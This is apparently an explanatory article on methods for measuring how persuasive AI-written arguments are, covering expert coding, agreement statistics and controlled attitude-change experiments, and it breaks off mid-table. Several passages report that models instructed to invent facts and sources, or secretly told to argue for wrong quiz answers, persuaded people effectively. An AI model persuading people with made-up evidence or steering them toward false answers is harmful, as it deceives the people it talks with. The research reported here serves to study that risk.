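# Expert coding and measured attitude change as tests of how persuasive language models are

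## What does it mean to measure how persuasive an AI-written argument is?

Persuasion is the attempt to change what people think or do through communication, while leaving them free to refuse. Politicians, advertisers and charities depend on it, and scholars have studied it since ancient Greece. A large language model, a program that has learned to produce text from huge amounts of existing text, can write a competent argument for almost any position in seconds. Anyone has been able to use one for this since about 2022.

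Researchers measure how persuasive AI-written arguments are in two main ways. They can ask specialists, often social psychologists, to grade the arguments' qualities, or they can show the arguments to people and check whether anyone's opinion changes. The two methods can give different answers about the same text, and much of the confusion comes from the ambiguity of the word "persuasive."

### What an argument can change

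*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey that now includes work from as late as October 2025, defines persuasion as any intentional attempt to change a person's attitudes, beliefs or behaviour in a chosen direction. Researchers ask different questions to measure attitudes, beliefs and behaviour.

A belief is the acceptance that a statement is true, for instance that charging drivers to enter the city centre would cut traffic. An attitude is a fairly lasting overall judgement of a person, issue or thing, ranging from negative to positive, according to the American Psychological Association definition quoted in *Mental health nurses' measured attitudes to people and practice*. Someone can believe that the charge would cut traffic and still oppose it because they drive to work. An intention is what a person plans to do, such as voting for the charge,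 and behaviour is what they actually do. Campaigns usually aim to change behaviour, but it is the hardest of the four to observe, so many studies ask people what they intend instead.

An argument can change one of these without changing the others. In one experiment that Noels and colleagues describe, a conversation with a language model weakened people's beliefs that eating meat is "necessary" or "natural", but not that it is "nice" or "normal". The gap between attitudes and behaviour matters more in practice. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people, in which chatbots raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. The experiments provided no evidence that larger effects on attitudes came with larger effects on behaviour.

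### Two arguments for one policy

Suppose two language models each write 250 words in favour of the city-centre charge. An expert on persuasion rates argument A six out of seven and argument B four. A has a clear structure, handles its evidence carefully and answers the obvious objection, while B is closer to a list of facts.

Researchers then recruit 900 residents and split them at random into three groups of 300. One group reads A, another reads B, and the third, the control group, reads something unrelated to show what opinion would have been without any argument. Afterwards everybody rates their support for the charge from 0 to 100. The control group averages 48, the readers of A average 50 and the readers of B average 55. So A, the expert's favourite, raised average support by two points, while B raised it by seven.

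The standard way to measure how persuasive an argument is is to compare its readers with a control group. Noels and colleagues cite a study of propaganda in which 47% of people who read a human-written article agreed with its thesis, as did 43.5% of those who read an article by GPT-3, an early language model. Both figures need to be compared with the roughly 24% who agreed without reading anything.

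The expert and the residents can both be right about A and B. The simplest explanation is that they were given different tasks. The expert graded a text, while the residents gave only their own opinions of the charge, from which the researchers calculated the effect by subtraction.

An expert is also an unusual reader. Most residents may have heard A's best reason years ago and made up their minds about it, while B may contain something new to them about bus journey times. The expert may mark an argument down for faults that don't make it less persuasive to its audience, possibly including inaccuracy. A careful expert would presumably mark B down for a wrong figure that most residents would never notice. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, counted the checkable claims that AI and human persuaders made in live text conversations.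 Conditions with more claims per conversation produced larger shifts of opinion, and inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones. These are correlations from conversations, so they may not hold for a 250-word written argument.

Experts don't obviously do better when they forecast an argument's effect instead of grading its quality. According to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), the political scientist Joshua Kalla and coauthors asked campaign professionals and members of the public to predict how well 172 political messages would work. The professionals were no more accurate than the public.

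Chance is another possible explanation. Another expert might have preferred B, and with 300 people in each group, a five-point gap could partly reflect which people happened to be assigned to each group.

### Seeming persuasive and being persuasive

Suppose the researchers had asked the residents which argument was more convincing instead of asking their opinion. Many might have picked A. They could admire it, as the expert did, and still not want to pay the charge.

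Research on health campaigns distinguishes perceived effectiveness from actual effectiveness. *Development and validation of the Alcohol Message Perceived Effectiveness Scale* (Jongenelis, Drane and colleagues, 2023) defines perceived effectiveness as the target audience's ratings of a message's likely persuasive impact, and actual effectiveness as the message's ability to produce the intended change in attitudes, intentions or behaviour. The paper's questionnaire measures the perceived effectiveness of messages about drinking less by asking people how far they agree that a message "motivates me to reduce the amount of alcohol I drink" or "is easy to understand". Answers to the motivation item modestly predicted what drinkers reported doing three weeks later, but answers to the item about being easy to understand did not.

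Bruns, Gaudeul and Nohlen (2026), in *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation*, asked 5,121 Europeans how far they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, then showed them each statement again and asked how convincing it was. On a six-point scale, true statements scored 4.50 for agreement and 4.36 for being convincing. False statements scored slightly higher for being convincing (3.43) than for agreement (3.31). The gaps are small, and the two measures mostly moved in the same direction. On this evidence, a rating of persuasiveness is a rough guide to agreement but a poor guide to the size of an effect.

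Other evidence for such ratings is usually a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that shows how closely two measures rise and fall together, with 0 meaning no such relationship. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* pooled 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between perceived effectiveness and attitude. This is a correlation across people, while the question about A and B is about arguments. A resident who already supports the charge will tend to like any argument for it, and that alone produces a positive correlation even if neither argument changed anyone's mind. Jongenelis and colleagues note that when the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe checked whether the message with the better ratings also had the larger effect, the two matched only 58% of the time, which was not statistically different from chance.

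The literature on AI mixes the two kinds of measure. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found studies that counted attitude change, intentions, compliance, policy support or perceived effectiveness as persuasion. The analysts used the measure from each study that came closest to a real change in belief or behaviour. They warned that perceived effectiveness may overstate success, partly because people give answers they think look good.

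### Contents, quality and effect

Three questions tend to get run together here: what an argument contains, how good it is, and what it does to an audience.

Readers can tell from the text alone whether an argument gives a statistic or answers an objection, and two careful people can often agree on such things. For *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), two researchers separately labelled the sales tactics in 75 product descriptions. They agreed in all 75 cases on whether the description played up the product's good points.

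Judging the quality of a text requires a standard. A philosopher might grade A and B on logic and a newspaper editor might grade them on clarity, so the two could disagree even if both understood the texts.

How persuasive an argument is depends on who reads it. The same 250 words may persuade cyclists and annoy car commuters, so an argument has no single effect that a reader could identify from the text alone.

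Counting the persuasion techniques in a text can give the wrong idea of how well it persuades. In an experiment, Bruns and colleagues took plain statements and added well-known techniques, such as name-calling, loaded language and appeals to authority. On average, people agreed slightly less with the new versions, and name-calling lowered agreement the most. Noels and colleagues describe a study with a similar result for AI-written text. Language models used fewer persuasive strategies than human experts did, by a computer's count, but readers preferred the models' texts.

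### Where a score comes from

A published score for an argument's persuasiveness can come from four kinds of source. In each case researchers observe one thing and infer another.

| Source of the score | What researchers observe | What they infer |
|---|---|---|
| Expert coders | The labels or grades that trained specialists give a text | The text has those qualities and, sometimes, will therefore persuade |
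| Ordinary readers who rate the text | How convincing readers call it | It would convince them, or people like them |
| Participants whose attitudes researchers measure | Stated opinions, with and without the argument | The argument caused the difference, and the answers reflect real attitudes |
| AI judges and simulated persuadees | A language model's output | People would respond in the same way |

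In full expert coding, trained specialists apply written rules to each text. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) used a simpler version. Two law graduates read 180 pairs of AI-written legal arguments and picked the one in each pair that they thought more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 pairs, while random picks would have agreed on about 90. The study recorded the graduates' judgments and did not measure whether the arguments persuaded any judges.

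Ordinary readers find the task just as hard. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), which describes a method for generating text, pairs of readers agreed on the more persuasive of two arguments 56% of the time. When readers disagree this often, there may be no single correct answer, but an average over many readers can still be informative.

Measuring attitude change in participants tests persuasion more directly than expert coding does. In the conversation experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people rated their agreement with a policy on a slider from 0 to 100, talked with an AI or human persuader, and rated it again. The control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. Because participants were assigned at random, a difference between the groups has few explanations other than the conversation. It is still uncertain whether the ratings reflect real attitudes and whether any change lasts.

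An AI judge is a language model that scores the text. A simulated persuadee is a language model that plays the reader and reports whether its position has changed. Both are cheap to run, but both need checking against people. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used online discussions in which people stated an opinion and then confirmed whether a reply had changed it. They asked models to make the same judgment. Agreement with the humans ranged from 0.079 to 0.178, on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

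### What people use the scores for

One use of measuring persuasiveness is to rank models and techniques. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. They found that extra training and better prompts could raise persuasiveness by as much as 51% and 27% respectively. But a ranking can depend on who or what does the scoring. In the study with the law graduates, AI judges consistently rated OpenAI's GPT-4o the least persuasive of the models, but neither graduate ranked it last.

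Psychologists use scores of argument strength to test theories of persuasion. The elaboration likelihood model, a leading account, holds that people with the motivation and ability to think about a message respond to the quality of its arguments, while others rely on cues such as who is speaking. To test this, researchers must distinguish strong arguments from weak ones before measuring attitude change, because if they defined strong arguments as those that persuaded people, no result could count against the theory.

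People also use scores to judge risks, such as whether a model could swing a vote or talk people out of their money. The difference between a rating and an effect is most obvious here, because even an expert's rating of a model's prose doesn't measure how much it changes what people do. When Hackenburg and colleagues let people donate part of a £1 bonus after a conversation, professional fundraisers raised the average gift to Save the Children by about 7 pence over the control group, and an AI raised it by about 21 pence.

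## How do experts code the qualities of an argument?

In expert coding, at least two people separately answer a list of specific questions about an argument, following written rules. Nobody else can check a single overall score, such as six out of seven, because it might reflect the evidence, the structure or the expert's taste in prose. In his lecture slides *Resources for Computational Argumentation*, the computer scientist Henning Wachsmuth lists the steps in roughly this order: choose the texts, define what to code, choose the coders, write their guidelines, run a pilot, compute how much the coders agree, and fix errors.

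### What coders look for

A descriptive code records whether something is in the text, such as whether an argument for the city-centre charge cites evidence. An evaluative code grades the text against a standard, such as how strong the reasoning is. A predictive code is a forecast about readers, such as whether the argument will persuade the residents. One codebook can include all three on the same scale, and they can look alike in a spreadsheet.

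Many codebooks start from Aristotle, who divided the means of persuasion into logos (reasoning), ethos (the speaker's credibility) and pathos (emotion). *A Generalizable Rhetorical Strategy Annotation Model Using LLM-based Debate Simulation and Labelling* (Ji, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) splits logos into empirical and causal arguments, because earlier studies had used "logos" sometimes for evidence and sometimes for logic. Empirical arguments rely on statistics, examples, anecdotes or citations. Causal arguments reason from an action to its consequences, with or without evidence. The scheme also includes emotional arguments, which use impassioned or provocative language to express or stir feelings, and moral arguments, which appeal to right and wrong, justice, duty or the greater good.

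One sentence can use several of these strategies. "Drivers have no right to fill our children's lungs with fumes" is moral, emotional and at least a little causal. So the coders in that study rated every argument on each of the four strategies, from 1 (definitely not using it) to 5 (definitely using it), instead of picking one label.

A more elaborate scheme comes from Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*. They surveyed theories of good argument from Aristotle onwards and arranged the qualities they found into 15 dimensions. One is overall quality, and the other 14 fall into three families. (A premise, in the table, is a reason offered for a conclusion.)

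| Main quality | An argument has it if | Parts that coders score separately |
|---|---|---|
| Cogency (logic) | its premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to support it | acceptability, relevance and sufficiency of the premises |
| Effectiveness (rhetoric) | it persuades its target audience, or strengthens agreement the audience already has | credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, appropriate style, arrangement |
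| Reasonableness (dialectic) | it helps to resolve the issue in a way the audience can accept | acceptability to the audience, contribution to a resolution, rebuttal of foreseeable objections |

The scheme mixes all three kinds of code: descriptive, evaluative and predictive. Recording whether a text answers an objection at all is close to description, while judging whether its premises are sufficient is evaluation. Effectiveness is defined by a text's effect on its audience, so a coder who scores it from the text alone is predicting that effect.

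Wachsmuth and colleagues left "strength" off their list of qualities because its meaning is unclear. They cite the philosopher Chaïm Perelman, who asked whether a strong argument is one that persuades its audience or one that ought to. Researchers still use the scheme despite such gaps. In *What Pulls the Strings?* (2025), two researchers adapted it to complaints about software, and *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) uses AI models to compare arguments on the scheme's three main qualities.

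### From codebook to scores

A term like "cogency" is too vague to code with, so the codebook has to define what earns each score. For example, de Wynter and Yuan (2025) had people code debates in which at least one side was a language model, in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*. Coders judge whether an argument gives reasons for its thesis, scoring it 0 if there are none, 1 if there are some but they are hard to link to the thesis, and 2 if there are reasons that support it.

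Even short rules like these contain choices that affect the results. In the same codebook, a speaker gets a 2 for dealing with counterarguments if they have answered all of them or have not faced any. A coder who follows this rule will therefore give an opening statement full marks for handling objections.

Pilot rounds reveal some of these problems. After theirs, de Wynter and Yuan replaced "premises" with "reasons" and added rules for arguments that leave a step unstated. In the pilot by Wachsmuth and colleagues, seven members of the team scored 20 online comments on all 15 dimensions, using simple guidelines drawn from the definitions. Their agreement was at most 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They discussed the results and rewrote much of the guidelines. They also cut the scoring scale from four points to three, because coders had rarely used the top and bottom scores.

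There doesn't seem to be a right number of points for the scale, since other researchers have made the opposite choice. *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (2020) applied a simplified version of the scheme to 5,285 arguments. Four people with advanced degrees in linguistics tested the guidelines in a series of pilots, and their feedback favoured five points over three. Under the final guidelines, coders scored only overall quality and the three main qualities, and the finer parts became questions for them to think about.

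Coders usually train by practising on texts from outside the study, comparing answers and learning where they have misread the rules. This training can be fairly light. Ji and colleagues, for example, gave their coders one session on the four strategies and then a quiz.

Then the researchers hide who wrote each text, which matters a lot when some of the writers are machines. De Wynter and Yuan played audio versions of their debates to three groups of five listeners. The group that didn't know AI was involved reported changing position 62% of the time, against about 34% in the two groups that had been warned. The warned listeners were also harsher about the model's arguments. With only five people in a group these percentages are imprecise, but they are a good reason not to tell coders which texts AI wrote. An attentive coder could still have guessed from the style, because the models in these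 debates always wrote grammatical, well-constructed text, while their human opponents had to compose and type on the spot.

Each coder then codes the texts alone. Researchers should calculate agreement from these first answers, because coders who have already discussed a case tend to agree about it.

For their main study, Wachsmuth and colleagues took 320 posts from a debate website, all written by people, on 16 issues such as whether to ban plastic water bottles. The three coders, two with doctorates and one doctoral student, came from two universities and a company. They were specialists in the computer analysis of arguments, not in social psychology. *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* (2020) notes that all three had co-written the original paper, so they were applying rules they had helped to write. They judged 304 of the 320 posts to be arguments and scored each from 1 to 3 on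 every dimension. They chose "cannot judge" once in more than 14,000 judgements.

The last step is to turn the coders' scores into one score per text. Coders can discuss a disagreement until they agree, another coder can break the tie, or the researchers can use the majority or average score without resolving the disagreement. Wachsmuth and colleagues used the majority score, or a 2 (medium) when all three coders differed. One post in favour of banning water bottles got a 3, a 1 and a 2 for effectiveness, so its final score was 2, although only one of the three experts had rated it medium. The second release of the data, *Dagstuhl-15512-ArgQuality* (2017), includes each coder's scores alongside the majority and the mean, so readers can see such disagreements. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) reviews argument quality datasets, with particular attention to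 whether they include each coder's scores.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose two coders judge whether each of 100 arguments cites evidence. They both say yes to 40 and no to another 40. They disagree on the other 20, with each coder saying yes to 10 of them.

| | Coder 2: yes | Coder 2: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coder 1: yes** | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| **Coder 1: no** | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| **Total** | 50 | 50 | 100 |

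They agree on 80 arguments out of 100, so observed agreement is 0.80. But two people who tossed coins would also agree quite often. Each coder said yes half the time, so by luck alone both would say yes to a quarter of the arguments (0.5 × 0.5) and both would say no to another quarter. Chance agreement is 0.50. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the coders actually achieved:

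kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

The correction matters most when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose the coders both say yes to 78 arguments, both say no to only 2, and again disagree on 20, with each coder saying yes to half of those. Observed agreement is still 0.80, but each coder now says yes 88% of the time, so chance agreement rises to 0.79 (0.88 × 0.88 plus 0.12 × 0.12) and kappa falls to 0.05. The coders agree that most arguments cite evidence, but they agree on which ones don't little more often than they would by chance.

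Cohen's kappa in its basic form handles two coders and treats every disagreement as equally bad. That is a poor fit for a scale from 1 to 3, where a 1 against a 3 is a bigger disagreement than a 1 against a 2. A weighted version of kappa fixes this problem. Krippendorff's alpha does too, and it also copes with more than two coders, small samples and missing answers. Alpha starts from disagreement:

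alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

For the coders in the table, observed disagreement is 0.20. The disagreement expected by chance, calculated by pooling all 200 answers, is 0.5025, so alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.5025, or 0.602. With two coders and yes-or-no answers, the two statistics are usually close. Klaus Krippendorff's rule of thumb is to rely on codes with an alpha of at least 0.80 and to draw only tentative conclusions from those between 0.667 and 0.80.

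None of the 15 dimensions in the water-bottle study meets that standard. Alpha ranged from 0.26 for emotional appeal to 0.51 for overall quality, and even these figures overstate the agreement among all three coders, because Wachsmuth and colleagues reported them for whichever two agreed most. At least two of the three coders gave the same score in 87.5% to 98% of cases, depending on the dimension, but even three people picking scores from 1 to 3 at random would produce a majority 78% of the time.

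Rebuttal of objections had the highest majority agreement, 98%, but nearly the lowest alpha, 0.27. Hardly any of the posts rebutted anything, and 231 of the 304 got the lowest score while only one got the highest. This is the same problem as in the second example above, but in real data.

When agreement between coders is low, a single expert's score for a single text carries little information. The scores still have some value, because averaging several coders cancels out some of the noise, and experts who differ over emotional appeal may simply respond to different things.

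### Agreement without validity

High agreement shows that coders apply a rule in the same way, but not that the rule is valid, meaning that it captures the quality it is supposed to measure. If a codebook defined strong reasoning as naming at least three sources, two careful coders would agree almost every time and kappa would be close to 1. But a language model that invented three sources would get full marks.

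Experts can agree on odd scores. The post in favour of banning water bottles contains the claim that "big companies get 1000% of the profit", yet two of the three experts gave it the top score for both the acceptability of its premises and its overall quality.

It is also unclear whether the coders were scoring 15 different things. In the same study, overall quality correlated with cogency at 0.84, effectiveness at 0.81 and reasonableness at 0.86, and cogency and effectiveness correlated with each other at 0.81. Good arguments may tend to be good in every way, or a coder who likes a post may mark it up on every quality, and we can't tell which from the correlations alone.

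How to check validity depends on the kind of code. A descriptive code must be compared with what is known to be in the text. Ji and colleagues could make this comparison unusually clearly because a language model had written the arguments under instructions either to use a given strategy or to avoid it. For each strategy, the human coders gave clearly higher scores to the arguments written to use it. These coders were 355 college-educated people recruited online, not specialists, which suggests that a descriptive code with a clear definition may not need an expert.

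Coding an argument's qualities may not require a human reader. *Persuasion Index* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that scores English text on 15 dimensions, including evidence, politeness, urgency and acknowledgement of the other side. It divides these into 55 smaller features and detects them mostly with word lists and simple rules. For most features, the score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on the number of matches per 100 words. Two matches give about 0.63, and eight or more give nearly 1. The team ran the program on four existing datasets, each with between 3,882 and 14,003 items.

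People checked both the word lists and the program's scores. A language model had suggested many of the words, and three of the researchers judged whether a sample of 218 belonged on the lists. Their alpha was 0.558, and they were unanimous on 67% of the words. Then, for each dimension, a judge who couldn't see the program's scores compared pairs of one high-scoring and one low-scoring text and chose the text that showed the quality more strongly. The choices matched the program's scores in 249 of 289 pairs (86%), compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They matched in all 20 pairs for politeness, 13 of 20 for specificity, and 5 of 9 for acknowledging the opponent's view.

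This is decent evidence that the index can distinguish texts at opposite ends of a dimension, though those are the easy cases. The results were less encouraging when Gong and colleagues split each word list in half and scored the same texts with both halves. The headline correlation of 0.90 compares each feature's average level over the whole collection. Text by text, 28 of the 30 features they tested had correlations below 0.35. Some of this is expected, because short posts may contain words from one half of a list and none from the other, but it is still a reason to be wary of the index's score for any single argument. Gong and colleagues also state that the program doesn't check facts, so an invented statistic counts as much as a real one.

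Evaluative codes are harder to validate, because no fact about the text determines whether its reasoning is good enough. Researchers can defend their standard, as Wachsmuth and colleagues did by building theirs from the major theories of argument. They can also check whether people who never saw the codebook reach similar verdicts. Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues did this in a companion study, *Argumentation Quality Assessment*, with 736 pairs of posts from the same website. Online workers had already picked the more convincing post in each pair and explained why in their own words, and other researchers had later sorted those reasons into labels. The experts' scores for overall quality correlated fairly well with the workers' choices, at 0.64.

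The workers' reasons for their choices were more informative than the choices themselves. In the pairs where workers objected to a post as abusive, their objections correlated perfectly with the experts' scores for acceptability to the audience. Complaints that a post was off topic had a correlation of 0.95 with the experts' scores for both the relevance of its premises and its contribution to resolving the issue. These two qualities are separate in theory, but the coders may not have been able to tell them apart.

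None of this can validate a code that predicts how an audience will respond. The workers said which post was more convincing, but nobody measured whether either post had changed their minds. The experts gave 184 of the 304 posts the lowest score for effectiveness and 9 the highest. Each score was a forecast about an audience that took no part in the study. Whether such forecasts are accurate is a separate question, and answering it requires measuring whether the audience's attitudes changed.

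### How psychologists defined a strong argument

Social psychologists have depended on strong and weak arguments in their experiments for decades, and their best-known procedure for judging an argument's strength doesn't rely on expert judgement alone.

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, who developed the elaboration likelihood model, needed strong and weak messages to test it. A typical topic was whether universities should make final-year students pass a comprehensive exam. One strong argument was that such exams had reversed a decline in test scores at other universities. One weak argument was that a friend of the author had taken the exam and now had a prestigious academic job.

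The researchers used readers' responses to determine which arguments were strong and which were weak. In the method they described in 1986, they first wrote a large number of arguments, some compelling and some specious. People from the population they planned to study rated how persuasive each argument was, and the researchers built a strong message from the highest-rated arguments and a weak message from the lowest. A new group then read one of the messages, with instructions to think about it carefully, and listed the thoughts it prompted. Judges sorted these thoughts into favourable, unfavourable and neutral. A message counted as strong if the thoughts were mostly favourable and weak if they were mostly unfavourable.

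In this procedure, judges coded the readers' thoughts, not the arguments. The standard for strength depended partly on how a particular audience responded, so it applies to that audience. A message that met the standard with American undergraduates around 1980 might not meet it with their parents.

The definition is less circular than it looks, because it leads to a prediction that could fail. The pretest records the thoughts of people who have been told to think hard, and the experiment then tests whether other people, with more or less reason to think, end up with different attitudes. But the procedure doesn't explain why an argument is strong, a question Petty and Cacioppo acknowledged they had put off. An expert who codes an argument's reasoning as strong is trying to answer that question, so the arguments coded as strong may differ from those classed as strong in these experiments.

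### Specialists who coded AI-written arguments

The two law graduates who compared AI-written legal arguments, for example, coded only their prediction of which argument would persuade a judge. Their agreement works out to a kappa of only about 0.11.

De Wynter and Yuan come closer to the full procedure. They hired five coders through an annotation company, with pay starting at $22 an hour and rising with seniority. The paper calls them professional annotators and doesn't present them as psychologists or experts in rhetoric. The five coded 51 debates containing 984 contributions, with 38 debates between a person and a model and 13 between two models. The coders weren't told that any of the debaters were models until they had finished.

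The experts first picked out the arguments in each contribution. They then assessed whether each argument gave reasons, whether the reasons were consistent, relevant and supportive, how convincing the argument was, and whether the speaker had dealt with counterarguments. They also gave each argument between −2 and 2 points. At the end they named a winner or declared a draw. In the debates between a person and a model, they rated 51% of the model's arguments as particularly good, compared with 31% of the person's.

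Coders agreed closely on the scores for individual arguments, with an average weighted kappa of 0.86, far higher than any in the water-bottle study. The narrow questions probably helped, and the coders' professional experience may have too. They agreed less on who had won the debate, with a kappa of only 0.41. In 27% of cases, the debater they named as the winner was not the one they had given more points.

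## How is a change in people's attitudes measured?

In an experiment on attitude change, researchers compare the answers of people who read an argument with those of people who didn't, so neither an expert nor anyone else has to judge whether the argument is good.

### The basic experiment

In the city-centre charge example, the researchers recruit adults, usually through a website that pays people to take part in studies, and ask them to rate their support for the charge from 0 to 100. Some experiments use a single question, while others average the answers to several to reduce the effect of slips and misreadings.

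A computer then randomly assigns each person to read either the argument for the charge or, in the control group, an unrelated text. Afterwards, everyone answers the original questions again.

Suppose the readers' average support rises from 50 to 58. It would be easy to report that the argument moved people by 8 points. But the control group's average has also risen, from 50 to 52, after reading about the history of skiing. Perhaps some people thought harder about the charge the second time they saw the question. Whatever the reason, about 2 of the 8 points would probably have appeared without the argument:

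effect = (58 − 50) − (52 − 50) = 6 points

Random assignment justifies the subtraction. No one can observe what a particular reader would have answered without the argument, but random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in age, politics, car ownership and everything else that might affect their answers, including things the researchers never thought to measure. The control group's change is therefore a good estimate of how the readers would have changed anyway. The 6 points are an average, so every reader may have moved a little, or a few may have moved a lot while most did not change.

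The comparison is only fair if the groups stay as the computer assigned them. Analysts therefore keep people in their group even if they barely glanced at the text, because careful readers differ from careless ones in other ways too. Dropouts are harder to handle. In the first two of the four conversation experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, more people left the groups with human persuaders than left the AI and control groups. This would make the humans look more persuasive than they were if those who left were mostly unpersuaded, and less persuasive if they were mostly persuaded. The team used a method called Lee bounds to recalculate the AI's lead under the least favourable assumptions about who had left, and the AI was still more persuasive.

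### How many people it takes

People disagree about most policies, so two random groups will have slightly different average attitudes even if neither reads anything. Researchers need enough people to tell the effect of an argument from this chance difference.

Suppose answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, which means that roughly two-thirds of people fall within 25 points of the average. With n people in each group, the typical size of a chance difference between the two averages, the standard error, is:

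standard error = 25 × √(2/n)

Researchers usually want a test that raises a false alarm no more than 5% of the time when the argument does nothing. The observed difference must then be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. They also want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of passing the test if the argument really works, and this requires the true effect to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. So the true effect must equal 2.80 standard errors. For an effect of 2 points:

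n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 2² ≈ 2,450 people per group

Asking for people's position at the start greatly reduces the number of participants an experiment needs, because most of the variation in final answers comes from opinions people already held. If first and final answers correlate at 0.8, the first answer accounts for 0.8², or 64%, of the variation in the final one. Analysts can remove that part by using a regression to predict each person's final answer from their first, then comparing the groups on what remains. This leaves 36% of the variation, so the required sample shrinks in proportion, to about 880 people per group. Subtracting the first answer from the last, as in the example above, is a little less efficient and would require about 980.

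Detecting an effect half as large requires a sample four times as large, because the sample-size formula squares the effect. This matters most when researchers compare two models, which may both write effective arguments, with effects that differ by only a point.

| True difference between groups | People per group, final answer only | People per group, first answer also known |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 270 | 100 |
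| 2 points | 2,450 | 880 |
| 1 point | 9,800 | 3,530 |

Even when participants give a first answer, detecting a one-point difference between two models takes about 7,000 people. This helps explain why the study of 19 models had 76,977 participants, and why cost discourages some researchers from running experiments.

The same arithmetic applies to argument B's 5-point lead over argument A, with 300 readers each. With a standard deviation of 25 and no first answer from readers, the 95% confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 1 point to 9, so B was probably more persuasive. But the interval for A's own 2-point effect runs from −2 to 6, so A may have had no effect.

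### Two early experiments on written arguments

*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments run with 4,829 Americans in November and December 2022. Participants rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100, read a message of roughly 200 to 300 words, and rated their support again. The control group read about an unrelated topic, such as skiing.

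In the first two experiments, GPT-3 and its successor GPT-3.5 wrote 50 messages for each policy, and members of the public wrote another 50, with a $100 bonus for the most persuasive writer. Each participant read one randomly chosen message, so the results don't depend on any single message. The third experiment used only AI messages, each about one of four policies, including a carbon tax and paid parental leave.

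| Policy | Participants | Effect of AI messages (95% interval) | Effect of human messages (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public smoking ban | 1,203 | 3.62 points (1.92 to 5.32) | 3.36 points (1.67 to 5.05) |
| Assault weapons ban | 2,016 | 1.81 points (0.69 to 2.93) | 2.35 points (1.23 to 3.47) |
| One of four other policies | 1,610 | 3.15 points (2.31 to 3.99) | Not tested |

All five intervals exclude zero, so the messages did change people's stated support, though not by much. The comparison between AI and human writers is less conclusive. On the smoking ban, the AI messages did 0.26 points better than the human ones, with an interval from −1.60 to 2.12. This is consistent with no difference, but also with a two-point lead for the AI, which would be large compared with the messages' effects.

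These experiments were more precise than the worked example suggests. The team calculated that the third experiment, with about 800 people per group, had 95% power to detect an effect of 1.23 points. Under the assumptions above, the smallest effect it could detect with that power would have been about 2.7 points. People's first and last answers must therefore have correlated at well over 0.8, probably because they answered the same set of questions twice within a few minutes.

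In April 2024 Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a simpler experiment, *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*. They chose 28 topics on which few people have firm views, such as rules for emotional AI companions, and wrote a claim for and a claim against each. Participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument for it of about 250 words, and rated their support again. The score was the second rating minus the first. Three people read each argument, and 3,832 took part in all.

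Within each of two size classes, newer Claude models scored higher than older ones. Claude 3 Opus scored highest of the models, and its score did not differ significantly from that of the human writers. These models are long out of date, but the design is still a useful example of the uses and limits of a control group.

The team's control group read arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and their answers hardly changed. This is good evidence that people weren't clicking at random or agreeing with whatever they had just read. But it doesn't show how much support for regulating AI companions would have drifted if people had only answered the question twice, because someone who is certain of a fact has no reason to reconsider it. The published scores are therefore more like the 8 in the worked example than the 6. Comparisons between models should still be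 valid, since any drift would presumably have raised all the scores about equally.

Three readers are also far too few to score a single argument. The averages are informative only because they pool dozens of claims and, for the models, four prompts. One prompt allowed the model to make up facts and sources, and the arguments it produced with that prompt were the most persuasive overall. This kind of experiment measures how much an argument persuades its readers, whether or not the argument is true.

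Anthropic also tried to automate the whole procedure by replacing the participants with models, but the models' scores correlated poorly with people's. The team suspected that models might favour their own arguments or agree too readily with any argument.

### Choices with money at stake

Participants have no money at stake when they move a slider, so some researchers measure choices that affect what participants earn. Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid people for correct quiz answers while a persuader tried to influence their answers.

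The first of two experiments had 1,242 American participants. Some took a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers, and the most accurate won a £10 bonus. A fifth of the quiz takers worked alone. The rest discussed each question by text with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant, who could win £10 for being persuasive. For each question, the persuader received secret instructions to argue for either the right answer or the wrong one. The quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI and might or might not be helpful.

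People gave the answer that Claude wanted 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for the human persuaders. Neither figure is an effect. Someone who ignored their partner completely would still have "complied" about half the time, because the partner sometimes argued for the answer they would have given anyway. The people who worked alone provide a better baseline:

| Quiz takers | Correct answers when the partner argued for the right answer | Correct answers when the partner argued for the wrong answer |
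|---|---|---|
| With Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| With a human persuader | 78.0% | 62.4% |
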